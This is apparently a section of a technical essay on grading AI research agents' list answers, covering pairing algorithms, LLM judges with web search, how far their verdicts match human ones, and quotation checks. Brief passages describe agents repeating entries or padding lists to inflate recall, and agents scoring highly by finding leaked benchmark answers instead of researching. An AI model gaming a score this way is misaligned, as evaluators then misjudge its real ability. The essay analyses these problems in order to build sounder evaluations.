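When lists have no key column, grading requires another way to pair entries for comparison. If a judge compared each of agent A's 40 entries with each of the 50 reference items, it would make 2,000 comparisons. Giving the judge both full lists at once takes less computation, but Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that a judge tends to accept a whole list when most of it looks plausible.

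For ListQA they treat pairing as an assignment problem, like giving each worker one job so that the total cost is as low as possible. The program first computes the word overlap between every entry and every reference item:

overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the entry + words in the reference item)

A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap. The judge examines only these pairs and accepts or rejects each one. Any unpaired entry counts as wrong. For lists of length n, the number of judge calls grows with n instead of n squared, so agent A's answer needs at most 40 calls. The program still computes all 2,000 overlaps, but this takes almost no compute.

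The algorithm pairs items by word overlap, and the judge checks only those pairs, so it never considers the right pair if the algorithm chooses a wrong one. Suppose the reference list has "North Korea" and "South Korea" and the agent writes "Democratic People's Republic of Korea" and "Republic of Korea". Each of the agent's names shares only the word "Korea" with each reference name, so the two possible pairings have the same total overlap and the algorithm may choose either. If it chooses the wrong one, the judge correctly rejects both pairs, and two correct items count as two wrong entries and two omissions.

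An alias that shares no words with the reference name never reaches the judge. In one of Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's scoring examples, the wrong film "Wonderlus" isn't paired with the unmatched reference item "Kanarie" because the titles have no word in common. This is harmless there, but the same rule would leave "FBI" unpaired with "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A program could recover most such cases by giving the judge the unpaired entries and reference items as two short lists, much as WideSearch does with its keys.

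These errors are rare in ListQA, where most list elements are short names, titles and dates. Human checkers found 3,303 of 3,313 pairings correct. Replacing word overlap with a measure of similarity in meaning changed the overall scores of two models by less than 0.002. Lists that mix languages, or official and everyday names, would probably cause more errors.

The judge's verdicts are a larger source of error. They matched human verdicts on 92.8 percent of elements. Most of the elements were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would also have agreed with people fairly often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 92.8 percent isn't directly comparable with WideSearch's 98 percent, because a ListQA element can contain several facts and the judge has to accept or reject them together.

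This bundling can lower a score considerably. On a question about Californian stadiums, Claude Opus 4.6 returned three of the five, with five details for each, but one entry was rejected because it omitted one of the two teams that play at Chase Center. With two accepted entries out of three returned and five expected, its F1 was 0.50. If each name and detail had counted separately, 17 of the 18 returned items would have been correct, with 30 expected, and its F1 would have been 0.71.

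### Repeats and padding

One-to-one pairing also prevents an agent from raising its recall by repeating items. Suppose agent A lists each of its 30 correct items twice. Counting every entry that matches one of the 50 reference items would give 60 matches and a recall of 1.2. With one-to-one pairing, each reference item can match only once, so recall stays at 0.60. The 30 repeats count as unmatched entries, which lowers precision from 30/40 to 30/70, or 0.43.

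Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that another model, Qwen 3.5 35B, answered the stadium question with four entries, corrected itself partway through, and then repeated three of them. It scored 0.33, the score that two accepted entries out of seven would give. Without the repeats, two out of four would have given 0.44.

Padding a list with guesses can raise recall if some of them are right, but the wrong guesses lower precision. When asked which Academy Awards *All Quiet on the Western Front* won, Qwen 3.5 122B listed all four and added three that the film didn't win. Its recall was perfect, but its precision was 4/7 and its F1 was 0.73. A single vague entry can't match several reference items, because it can be paired with only one.

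### What counts as the same item

People can still reasonably disagree about the rules for deciding whether a returned item is equivalent to one on the reference list. For example, a hypothetical task asks which drug companies opened a factory in a certain country in 2024, and on what date. The reference list has five companies, and the agent returns five entries.

| Agent's entry | Reference item | Difficulty |
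|---|---|---|
| MSD, 12 March | Merck & Co., 12 March | Another name for the same company |
| Genentech, 3 June | Roche, 3 June | A subsidiary in place of its parent |
| Pfizer, 21 May | Pfizer, 20 May | The date is one day off |
| Novartis, 9 September | Novartis, 9 September | None |
| Novartis AG, 9 September | None left | A duplicate |
| Nothing | Bayer, 1 October | The agent missed it |

Adding one rule at a time changes the scores as follows. Each row of the table keeps the rules above it.

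| Rule | Correct | Entries counted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require identical text | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accept aliases | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Merge duplicates before counting | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Accept dates one day off | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Accept a subsidiary for its parent | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Few people would insist on identical text, since Merck & Co. does business as MSD outside the United States and Canada. But any of the other four rows would be a defensible choice for a benchmark, and F1 more than doubles from the first of these to the last, even though the agent's answer is the same.

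Merging duplicates affects only precision. ListQA's pairing doesn't merge them, so a repeated entry counts as an error. This penalty makes sense if the list is meant to be used as is, but it is harsh if a reader would just delete the extra line.

The right tolerance for dates depends on the set. A one-day difference hardly matters for a factory, where one source may give the date of the ceremony and another the first day of production. But in the concert table, a program that accepted dates one day off could confuse Taylor Swift's Vancouver concerts on 7 and 8 December 2024.

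The subsidiary raises a question of granularity, or how finely the list separates its items. Genentech belongs to Roche, so accepting it is reasonable if the question is about corporate groups but wrong if it is about the factory's legal owner. Conversely, if the reference list had Roche and Genentech as separate items and the agent wrote only "Roche", one-to-one pairing would credit it with only one, even if the agent meant the whole group. The task can avoid this problem by stating whether subsidiaries count separately.

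Written rules help the judge but don't cover every case. ListQA's prompt requires numbers to be right to the last significant figure, so if the reference is "120k", the judge should accept 115k and reject 113k. The prompt is less consistent about extra information. In one example, the judge should accept "Malia Obama" with a birthday that isn't in the reference answer. In another, it should reject an answer with Tom Brady's correct team and years because the answer adds touchdowns and other statistics that can't be confirmed from the reference.

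Stricter rules don't lower every system's score equally. *Ko-WideSearch* grades cells by fixed rules. For example, a year alone matches any full date in that year, and "12,742 km" matches "12742". A judge then rechecked the rejected names, places and free-text cells, and accepted those that meant the same as the reference. For the nine models with reported corrections, row F1 rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points. The weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B, gained least. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained most and moved from 0.9 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.1 ahead. More of the stronger models' rejected cells were correct answers in different words, so the strict rules had understated their lead over the weaker ones.

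## How the judge checks an item by searching the web

In the first pass over agent A's answer, twelve of the 40 entries matched nothing on the reference list. Each one could be the agent's mistake or a correct item missing from the list. Rules about aliases and dates can't settle which, so the judge has to search the web for evidence.

### The search loop

One entry usually contains several claims. If the task asks for clinical trials of mRNA vaccines that began in 2024, an agent that lists a trial claims that the trial exists, that it tests an mRNA vaccine and that it began in 2024. Checking these claims separately helps because a page that describes the vaccine may not give the start date.

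Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, split questions in this way to choose the best of several candidate answers. A model turns the question's requirements into sub-questions, retrieves evidence for each candidate, and labels every sub-question as supported, contradicted or not found. A judge that grades single items can use the same three labels:

```
check(item, condition):
    for each claim in split(item, condition):
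        evidence = empty
        verdict  = "not found"
        repeat at most 3 times:
            query    = write_query(claim, evidence)
            evidence = evidence + read(search(query))
            verdict  = decide(claim, evidence)
            if verdict is "supported" or "contradicted":
                stop searching for this claim
        save verdict and evidence

    if any claim is "contradicted":   return "contradicted"
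    if every claim is "supported":    return "supported"
    otherwise:                        return "not found"
```

"Not found" means the evidence doesn't clearly settle the claim either way. The judge may have found no relevant page, or several that discuss the trial without giving its start date.

The loop stops as soon as the judge has an answer. This saves money, but the judge then relies on the first page that gives a start date, even if that page is wrong. Checking the claims separately can also cause errors. If two trials have similar names, one page may confirm the vaccine type of the first and another page the start date of the second, and the judge will accept an entry that matches neither trial. Each claim therefore needs enough detail to identify its subject, such as the trial's registry number.

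Saved verdicts also make mistakes in the reference answers easier to find. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to 200 questions from the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, they found ten errors in the dataset. Some official answers did not meet one of the question's requirements, and some questions had more than one fully supported answer.

### SAFE and the fixed target

The loop follows the design of SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE grades long responses rather than lists. A language model splits the response into individual facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own (replacing "he" with a name, for example), and drops facts irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, the model writes a series of Google queries, reads the results, and decides whether they support the fact. SAFE used GPT-3.5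 Turbo and, according to *HalluLens*, searched Google through a service called Serper.

SAFE has only two verdicts for a relevant fact, supported and not supported, so a true fact that the searches miss gets the same verdict as a false one.

The score, called F1 at K, combines precision, the share of relevant facts that are supported, with the recall term described earlier, which depends on the fixed target K. If the earlier response with 48 supported facts also has 12 unsupported ones, its precision is 0.80 and its F1 at K = 64 is 0.77. At K = 178, its recall falls from 0.75 to 0.27 and its F1 falls to 0.40.

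Published scores depend just as much on K. *HalluLens* gives GPT-4 Turbo an F1 of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8, but an F1 of only 73.5 at K = 64, so many of its responses must have had well under 64 supported facts.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with those of crowdsourced annotators on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72 percent. They then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would be 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76, or about 0.93. Any mistakes that SAFE and the annotators shared would lower this figure.

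SAFE's verdicts also depend on where it searches. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a method for training models to be more factual, and uses a copy of SAFE that searches Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. The copy's counts had a correlation with the original's of 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts. A weaker match for unsupported facts makes sense, since a search can fail because the collection lacks the evidence. The gap could also arise because unsupported facts are probably rarer, which makes their count noisier.

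### OpenAI's browsing judges

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document released with the model, includes the full prompts for a similar judge. First, the model o3 lists the response's factual claims, each as a sentence that makes sense alone. It leaves out fiction, repetitions and anything irrelevant to the question. A program then groups the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch to another instance of o3, which has a browser. This instance may search the web up to three times per claim. It marks each claim true, false or unsure, and lists the address, an excerpt and a summary of each source it relied on.

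The second instance also sees the original question and response. If the list of claims misstates the response, the judge is supposed to notice and not count the misstatement as an error in the response. With batching, the judge can use one page to check several claims, which uses fewer resources than ten separate checks. But if the judge confuses the subject with a namesake, it can get several verdicts in the batch wrong.

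OpenAI ran this judge on questions from two public benchmarks and found that GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. Because o3 was both the judge and one of the models tested, a check against human verdicts would have been useful, but the card reports such a check only for a different judge.

That other judge also has web access and looks for major and minor errors in responses to typical ChatGPT prompts. People independently assessed the claims it had extracted and agreed with it on 75 percent of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements, concluded that the judge tended to find real errors the people had missed, and took this as a reason to trust it.

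This may well be right, since checking facts is tedious and people get careless. But the card doesn't state how many disagreements OpenAI inspected, how often the judge was right, or whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the judge's. It also doesn't mention rechecking the claims on which the judge and the people agreed. The people saw only claims that the judge had extracted, so the comparison can't show how many false claims the judge didn't extract.

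Suppose people and the judge assess 1,000 claims and disagree on 250, and the judge is right in three quarters of those, about the same share as for SAFE. The judge would still be wrong on about 60 claims, or 6 percent. That error rate would be good enough for many purposes, but it is large when the model under test gets only a few percent of its claims wrong.

OpenAI's 2026 cards keep the general method but describe it in less detail. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) again uses a judge with web access, now on three sets of difficult prompts: factual questions, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and medical, legal and financial questions. It reports the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were about 60 percent lower than its predecessor's on all three sets. The section on hallucinations (false statements that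 a model presents as fact) gives no figure for how often the judge agreed with people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses only conversations in which users flagged an error. It measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Repeated errors are presumably easier to grade, because the judge can check for a specific error. The card's section on this test doesn't describe the judge.

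The hallucination rates in Astra's launch post changed twice within about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post:

| Model | First version | Later on launch day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |

Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the first version and about a fifth in the second. OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't estimate how much of a two-point change could be due to chance.

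### A separate judge for each task

OpenAI's judge applies the same instructions to every response. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a separate judge for each of 130 web research tasks. Each judge is a Python script that a language model drafts and people correct in two stages. The script calls two tools, both of which run on OpenAI's o4-mini. The Extractor pulls names, prices and links out of the agent's answer, and the Verifier decides whether a statement holds.

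The Verifier checks a source by opening the page that the agent cited. The judge doesn't need to find the page itself, which removes one cause of error. But a correct item can fail because the agent gave a broken link.

The script arranges its checks as a tree. One task asks for five pieces of IKEA furniture within a budget. The tree has a branch for each piece, and the smallest checks on each branch have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the cited page shows the stated price. A check can be critical, which means that failing it fails everything directly above it. The score of any point in the tree is

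- 0, if any critical check directly below it falls short of 1
- otherwise, the average of the non-critical checks below it
- 1, if all the checks below it are critical and all pass

The agent scores 0.8 if it stays within the budget and four of its five pieces pass, but zero if it exceeds the budget. Wrongly rejecting one wardrobe therefore lowers the score by 0.2, while wrongly finding the agent over budget lowers it to zero.

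Some checks also depend on earlier ones. If a task asks for a paper and its first author's email address, the judge doesn't check the address if the agent gives the wrong paper. The average tree of checks has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. This design suits tasks that request a fixed number of items. For an open-ended set, a script can check every entry the agent returns, but it can't check for missing items that nobody anticipated.

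To test the judges, an evaluator who knew the tasks but hadn't built any judges repeated 720 of the smallest checks, taken from 30 answers. The evaluator agreed with the judges on 95.1 percent of them, all but 35. An experienced developer of the judges then reviewed those 35 with the evaluator and attributed 27 to human error. Of the other eight, three were mistakes by the Verifier. In four, the relevant text was in a collapsed section of the page that the automatic retrieval missed. In the last, one source gave the year as 2016 and another as 2017.

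*Mind2Web 2* leaves out the conflict between sources and counts seven errors in 720 checks, which gives the reported accuracy of 99.03 percent. The true figure may be close to that, but the evaluator made at least 27 mistakes in the same checks. Nobody rechecked the 685 verdicts on which the evaluator and the judges agreed, so any mistakes they shared were counted as correct. The second reviewer also had a stake in the result. Even seven errors could affect seven of the 30 answers, almost a quarter.

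### Where a search goes wrong

An error at any step from the query to the final score can lead to a wrong verdict. The table gives examples for the vaccine trial task.

| Problem | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No query finds the page | The registry lists the vaccine under a code name | False rejection |
| The page concerns a namesake | Two trials have the same acronym | Either error |
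| The source is poor | A press release gives a planned start date that later slipped | Either error |
| The page has changed | The registry has revised the date since the agent looked | Either error |
| The benchmark's answers have leaked | The judge finds a copy of the reference list | The list's errors look confirmed |
| "Not found" is scored as "false" | The only page about the trial is offline | False rejection |

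A judge needs a rule for conflicting sources. *Mind2Web 2* accepts a statement if at least one valid source supports it, so the answer with the year 2016 passed. This rule is lenient, since an agent searching the whole web can find support for many false statements. A stricter rule, such as requiring an official registry, would reject more true statements when the registry is incomplete.

Changed pages are a particular problem for tasks about prices or availability. An agent may report a price correctly on Monday, and the judge may reject the answer on Tuesday because the shop has changed the price. If the system keeps a snapshot of the page, a person can at least see what the judge read.

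Leaked answers affect both the agent and the judge. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak. A benchmark's questions and answers can enter a model's training data, or a web search can return them during the test. An agent that finds the reference list this way gets a high score without doing the research. The judge is no longer an independent check if it finds the list too. For example, if the list seems complete but omits two correct trials, the judge may count the omission as evidence against them. Published examples can also leak answers, as when a later search returns OpenRouter's graded answer about the Fresno clinics.

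The problem is common in fact-checking. Glockner and colleagues found leaked evidence for most of the misinformation claims in one web dataset, as Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. The usual defence is to keep part of the benchmark private. Gou and colleagues, for example, withhold the grading scripts for 120 of their 130 tasks and release only the task descriptions.

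### Finding evidence and using it

A verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge failed to find the evidence or misread it. Pavlíček and colleagues separated the two errors by saving every passage their judge read. They used 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims about facts in Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims that people checked on the web. The judge was a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. It could label a claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough information, or having conflicting evidence.

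In the first test, finding the evidence was easy because the judge searched small stores that held only the passages annotators had marked as relevant. A single search returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong.

One common error was a verdict of "not enough information" on a claim that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. This happened 34 times, and in 33 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence. The judge declined to decide in 15 of the 33, and an automatic rule replaced the judge's verdict in the other 18.

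The rules were meant to block verdicts without a supporting passage. One rule required an extra review of any claim about what somebody had said. It identified such claims by words like "declared" and "states", so it also sent a claim about the share of revenue that "goes to states" to review. The review withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct.

Other rejections came from contradictions within the judge's output. For a claim about Labor Day, the judge reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim but gave "supported" as its verdict. Because of the mismatch, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", although the reasoning had been right. Across ten judge models that read the same passages, 27 verdicts contradicted every passage assessment the model had made with confidence. In 19 of these cases, the assessments pointed to the right answer.

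When the judge itself declined to decide, it often required a more explicit statement than the annotators did. It didn't accept a description of a film as science fiction as proof that the film wasn't horror, and in some cases it didn't take a simple step such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. In a completeness task, such a judge would leave correct items as "not found" whenever the condition required a small inference. Larger models weren't reliably better. The nine-billion-parameter model declined, or had its verdict overruled, on 17 of 215 decidable claims, compared with 28 for a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't trace the evidence in that comparison, so some of these refusals may have been justified.

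In the second test, the judge checked the same claims against the full collections, which were 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the first two datasets and archived web pages for AVeriTeC. Accuracy with a single search fell on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Small store | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% |

On AVeriTeC, finding the pages the annotators had cited was difficult. The collections held all of these pages for only 39 claims, and the search gave the judge all of them for only six of those. But accuracy fell at least as much on the 39 claims as on the rest, so pages missing from the collections can't fully explain the drop.

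Additional searches made little difference. One procedure asked the model whether it had enough evidence before it stopped, another planned several questions in advance, and a third let an agent choose its own searches. None recovered more than a few points of the loss. The agent used eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single search, but returned complete evidence for fewer claims. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent's accuracy was 1.5 points lower than the single search's, which could be due to chance.

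The judge in these tests is far weaker than the best models available in late 2026, so the error rates probably don't apply to the strongest judges. The method still applies to them, and anyone who saves the passages and the judge's first verdict can use it to tell whether a grading system needs better searches, a better judge or better rules.

### When there is not enough information

The Wikipedia results are more troubling because almost the entire loss of accuracy was on claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information", which a judge should mark as "not found".

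| Claims | Correct, small store | Correct, full Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, with evidence | 57 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| FEVER, not enough information | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| FEVER 2.0, with evidence | 44 of 62 | 45 of 62 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information | 25 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

The small store had nothing about the subject of 39 of the 65 claims without enough information, so the judge had little to misread. Full Wikipedia has pages on these subjects, and when the judge had those pages, it declared the claim supported or refuted in 48 of its 51 errors.

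Those verdicts are errors only if the labels are still correct, and some may not be. An annotator may have missed a sentence that a search through 20.8 million passages can find. However, the FEVER labels mean that all of Wikipedia lacks the information, not just the small store, and the annotators could look beyond the pages they saw first. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the larger store doesn't by itself invalidate the labels. But they didn't check whether the passages justified the 48 verdicts, so we don't know how many of them are the judge's mistakes and how many are the annotators'. Reading the 48 verdicts with their passages would settle this and wouldn't take much work.

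If most of the labels are right, judges that search the open web have a serious problem. The web has far more pages on roughly the right subject than Wikipedia does. A wrong entry in agent A's answer may be a real vaccine trial that began in 2023, with dozens of pages about it, its sponsor and its sister trials. A judge that tends to reach a verdict whenever it has relevant text will accept some of these wrong entries.

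The scoring program also has to turn "not found" into a number. Zhao and colleagues tested three values, keeping "supported" at 1 and "contradicted" at 0. The table shows the share of questions for which GPT-5-mini ended up with the right answer under each value.

| Value of "not found" | BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 77.0% |
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 73.5% |

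Treating missing evidence as support clearly hurts, while treating it as a contradiction does no harm in this test. But the test only required ranking candidate answers to the same question, whereas in grading, the value given to missing evidence goes directly into the score. Suppose the judge accepts 30 of agent A's 40 entries, contradicts four and finds nothing either way on six. Precision is 30/40, or 0.75, if the six count as wrong, and 30/34, or 0.88, if the program leaves them out. Publishing the number of "not found" verdicts next to the score would show readers how much the score depends on this choice.

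### When the search tool hides its limits

A judge's verdict can be wrong even when the search works as designed, because the tool may describe its results misleadingly. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. The archive had 4,772 documents matching the year 1920, but the date-search tool fetched at most 20. Its output began "Found 20 document(s)" and didn't mention the limit. The agent couldn't see the database or the code, so it had no way to know that 4,752 documents were missing.

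Jeffries wrote false answers to ten questions of this kind. One false answer was that the archive had exactly 20 documents from 1920 and that the search had returned all of them. Three language models each judged the same false answer twice, once with the original tool output and once with a version that began with a statement that these were the first 20 of 4,772 documents.

The judges accepted the false answers 30 times out of 30 with the original wording, but accepted none with the clear wording. The answers and the listed documents were the same both times, so the wording must have caused the change.

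The judges' mistakes were understandable, because they had been instructed only to check whether the tool output supported the answer. Jeffries therefore ran a further test that varied both the question and the evidence, using 46 false answers that agents had written about hidden result limits and incomplete searches. The table gives the share of verdicts that accepted the false answer.

| Question to the judge | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
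|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Prompting the judge to check for correctness made no difference until it also had the facts that the tool had left out.

The same kind of omission can cause a false "not found". Another of the archive's tools searched documents for a word but read only the first million characters of each. When it found nothing, it still reported that it had searched the full text. In one document, the word first appeared 72 characters past the limit. A judge that relied on this tool would have rejected a correct item. Jeffries found a similar problem in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, where a tool reported messages as not found when they were older than the part of the history it searched.

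These results don't show how often search tools mislead judges, because Jeffries chose cases known to fail. The clear wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent, so the disclosure alone might have had a smaller effect. The judges saw only one tool output and couldn't search again. A judge that could search month by month might detect a problem if several months also returned exactly 20 documents.

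The fix is mostly simple. A search tool should state how much it searched and how many results it left out, and the grading system should pass that information on to the judge. But clear wording did little to stop agents from mistaking one record for another. The archive numbered its documents and its page scans separately, and almost every document number was also the number of an unrelated scan. Even when the output labelled the document numbers, agents presented them as scan numbers or made a similar error in 94 percent of their answers. Jeffries concludes that the software has to reject the wrong kind of number. For agent A's trials, a program could compare the registry number in the entry with the one on the page before the judge reads anything else.

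## What word-for-word quotation proves and what it does not

A program that can compare registry numbers can also check the judge's evidence. For every claim, the judge records a verdict, the address of the page it relied on, and a passage copied from that page. The grading system saves a copy of the page (a page snapshot) in case the page later changes, and the program looks for the passage in that copy. For one of agent A's vaccine trials, a record could look like this:

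```
claim:     the trial began in 2024
verdict:   supported
address:   the trial's page in the registry
snapshot:  copy saved on 3 November 2026
passage:   "Study start: 14 March 2024"
```

### Finding the passage on the page

The check itself is short:

```
check_passage(passage, snapshot):
    passage = normalise(passage)
    page    = normalise(snapshot)

    if passage is very short:         return "rejected"
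    if passage occurs in page:        return "found"
    if passage contains an ellipsis:
        parts = split passage at each ellipsis
        if the parts occur in page in the same order:
            return "found"
    return "rejected"
```

If the program rejects a passage, the system can ask the judge to copy it again. After two or three failures, the system treats the claim as having no evidence. Passages must meet a minimum length because one like "2024" appears on almost any page.

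Normalising removes differences that don't affect the meaning. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can back up clinical answers with exact quotations. Their program converts text to lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, reduces runs of spaces to a single space, and removes reference numbers, list bullets and table markup. If a quotation has an ellipsis, the program ignores fragments shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones to appear in the right order. Normalising much further is risky because, for example, deleting all punctuation would make a dose of 1.5 mg match one of 15 mg.

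A program that checks quotations very strictly rejects many genuine ones. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions and give an excerpt, with line numbers, for each claim. A program compared the excerpts with the source, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the excerpts that failed this check into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications.

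| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | No match, even as a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 14.5% |

Exact comparison would have rejected about a fifth of GPT-5.4's excerpts, mostly because the model had shortened them with an ellipsis. Fewer than one in a hundred seem to have been invented. Of the six models, only Mistral Small 4 commonly invented excerpts. The right-hand column is approximate because Gemini did the sorting, and it agreed with a person in 89 of 100 sampled cases.

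Genuine quotations can also fail a word-for-word check because of how they are stored. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of plant and animal traits with 5.4 million quotations, of which 90.1 percent passed a plain string search. Some genuine quotations failed because the database put a backslash before every quotation mark, and others because the program searched the wrong column.

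Some types of source need their own treatment:

| Source | Why a genuine passage may fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Table | The judge rewrites a row as a sentence | Quote the cell with its row and column headings |
| PDF | The extracted text splits words at line ends or mixes two columns | Search the same extracted text that the judge read |
| Page in another language | The judge quotes its own translation | Store the original passage and the translation separately |
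| Distant sentences | The judge joins them without marking the gap | Require a separate passage for each |

Joined fragments can also cause the opposite error. Suppose a page reads: "The Norwegian vaccine trial did not open until 2025. The sponsor's flu trial began on 4 June 2024." A judge could quote this as "The Norwegian vaccine trial … began on 4 June 2024". Both fragments appear on the page in that order, so the program accepts a quotation that contradicts the page. Allowing an ellipsis only within a single sentence would prevent this particular error.

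Another way to avoid copying errors is to number the sentences on the page and have the judge return numbers instead of quotes. The program then looks up the text, so the judge can't misquote it, although it can still choose the wrong sentence.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026, all of the company Hosho) tested numbering the source sentences as part of a larger study of what information a judge needs. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in 166 answers that other models had written from retrieved passages. When the source sentences were numbered and the judge had to cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. The share of real errors it found fell by only half a percentage point. A false complaint resembles a false rejection in a completeness task, so numbering might also reduce false rejections.

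This is a modest effect from one judge on one set of answers. The team wrote down predictions before running its experiments, and only 32 of the 81 it tested met the thresholds it had set. The team reports these failures, but the numbering result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

### Four separate questions

The program's string search can find the passage, but it can't determine whether the passage concerns this item, whether it supports the claim, or whether the source is the right one to rely on.

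Suppose one of agent A's ten wrong entries is a trial that began in November 2023. Its registry page lists two dates:

```
Study start:   14 November 2023
First posted:  9 January 2024
```

The judge quotes "First posted: 9 January 2024" and accepts the trial as one that began in 2024. But that is the date the registry published the record, so the quotation doesn't support the claim, even though the passage is on the page, the page is about the right trial, and the registry is the best source for the start date. If the judge grades agent A's other 39 entries correctly, this error raises the agent's measured precision from 0.75 to 31/40, or 0.78.

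A quotation can match the page word for word and still not concern the item in question, because a passage often depends on something outside it. In *HANSEL*, by Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It sorted the listings by price and applied the student filter correctly, but searched in Highland Park. A string search would have found a quoted address and price on the page, but the error was visible only in the search box.

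The HANSEL system helps people check a web agent's answer. A language model reads the log of the agent's work and picks out the pages and snippets behind the answer. The system then reopens each page, reapplies the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the snippets. Two people reviewed all 532 snippets from 96 tasks and counted a snippet as valid only if it was visible on the page and relevant to the answer. They judged 446 valid, a precision of 0.838. The reviewers initially agreed on 484 snippets (kappa 0.63), so people also sometimes disagree about what counts as valid evidence.

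Some of the 86 invalid snippets weren't on the page because the model had quoted its own reasoning as page text. Others came from pages that were related to the task but hadn't contributed to the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam don't give the number of each. A string search would catch the first error if it covered only the stored page. The full log also contains the model's reasoning, so searching it would wrongly confirm those snippets.

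In a separate test, 14 people checked agents' answers with HANSEL and with an ordinary display that had links. They submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it. Correct answers took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without, so showing evidence in its original setting probably saves human reviewers some time.

In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test, genuine quotations failed most often because they did not support the claim. The researchers gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 questions, and asked for an exact quotation after each claim. A program checked the quotations, then a judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, decided whether each claim followed from its quotations alone. When a claim had some but not enough support, the judge searched the same sections for the missing evidence.

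| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after the judge's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the string check, but most of its claims included a detail that the quotation lacked. For example, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and its quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but not the week. Only two of its 645 claims with a genuine quotation had no support from that quotation.

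Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences contain more details to support. This explains only part of the difference, because Claude Opus 5 also did worse on sentences of similar length. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's labels and agreed well with it (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). For a completeness task, the obvious fix is to require one passage per claim, so that a quotation about the vaccine type can't also be counted as evidence of the start date.

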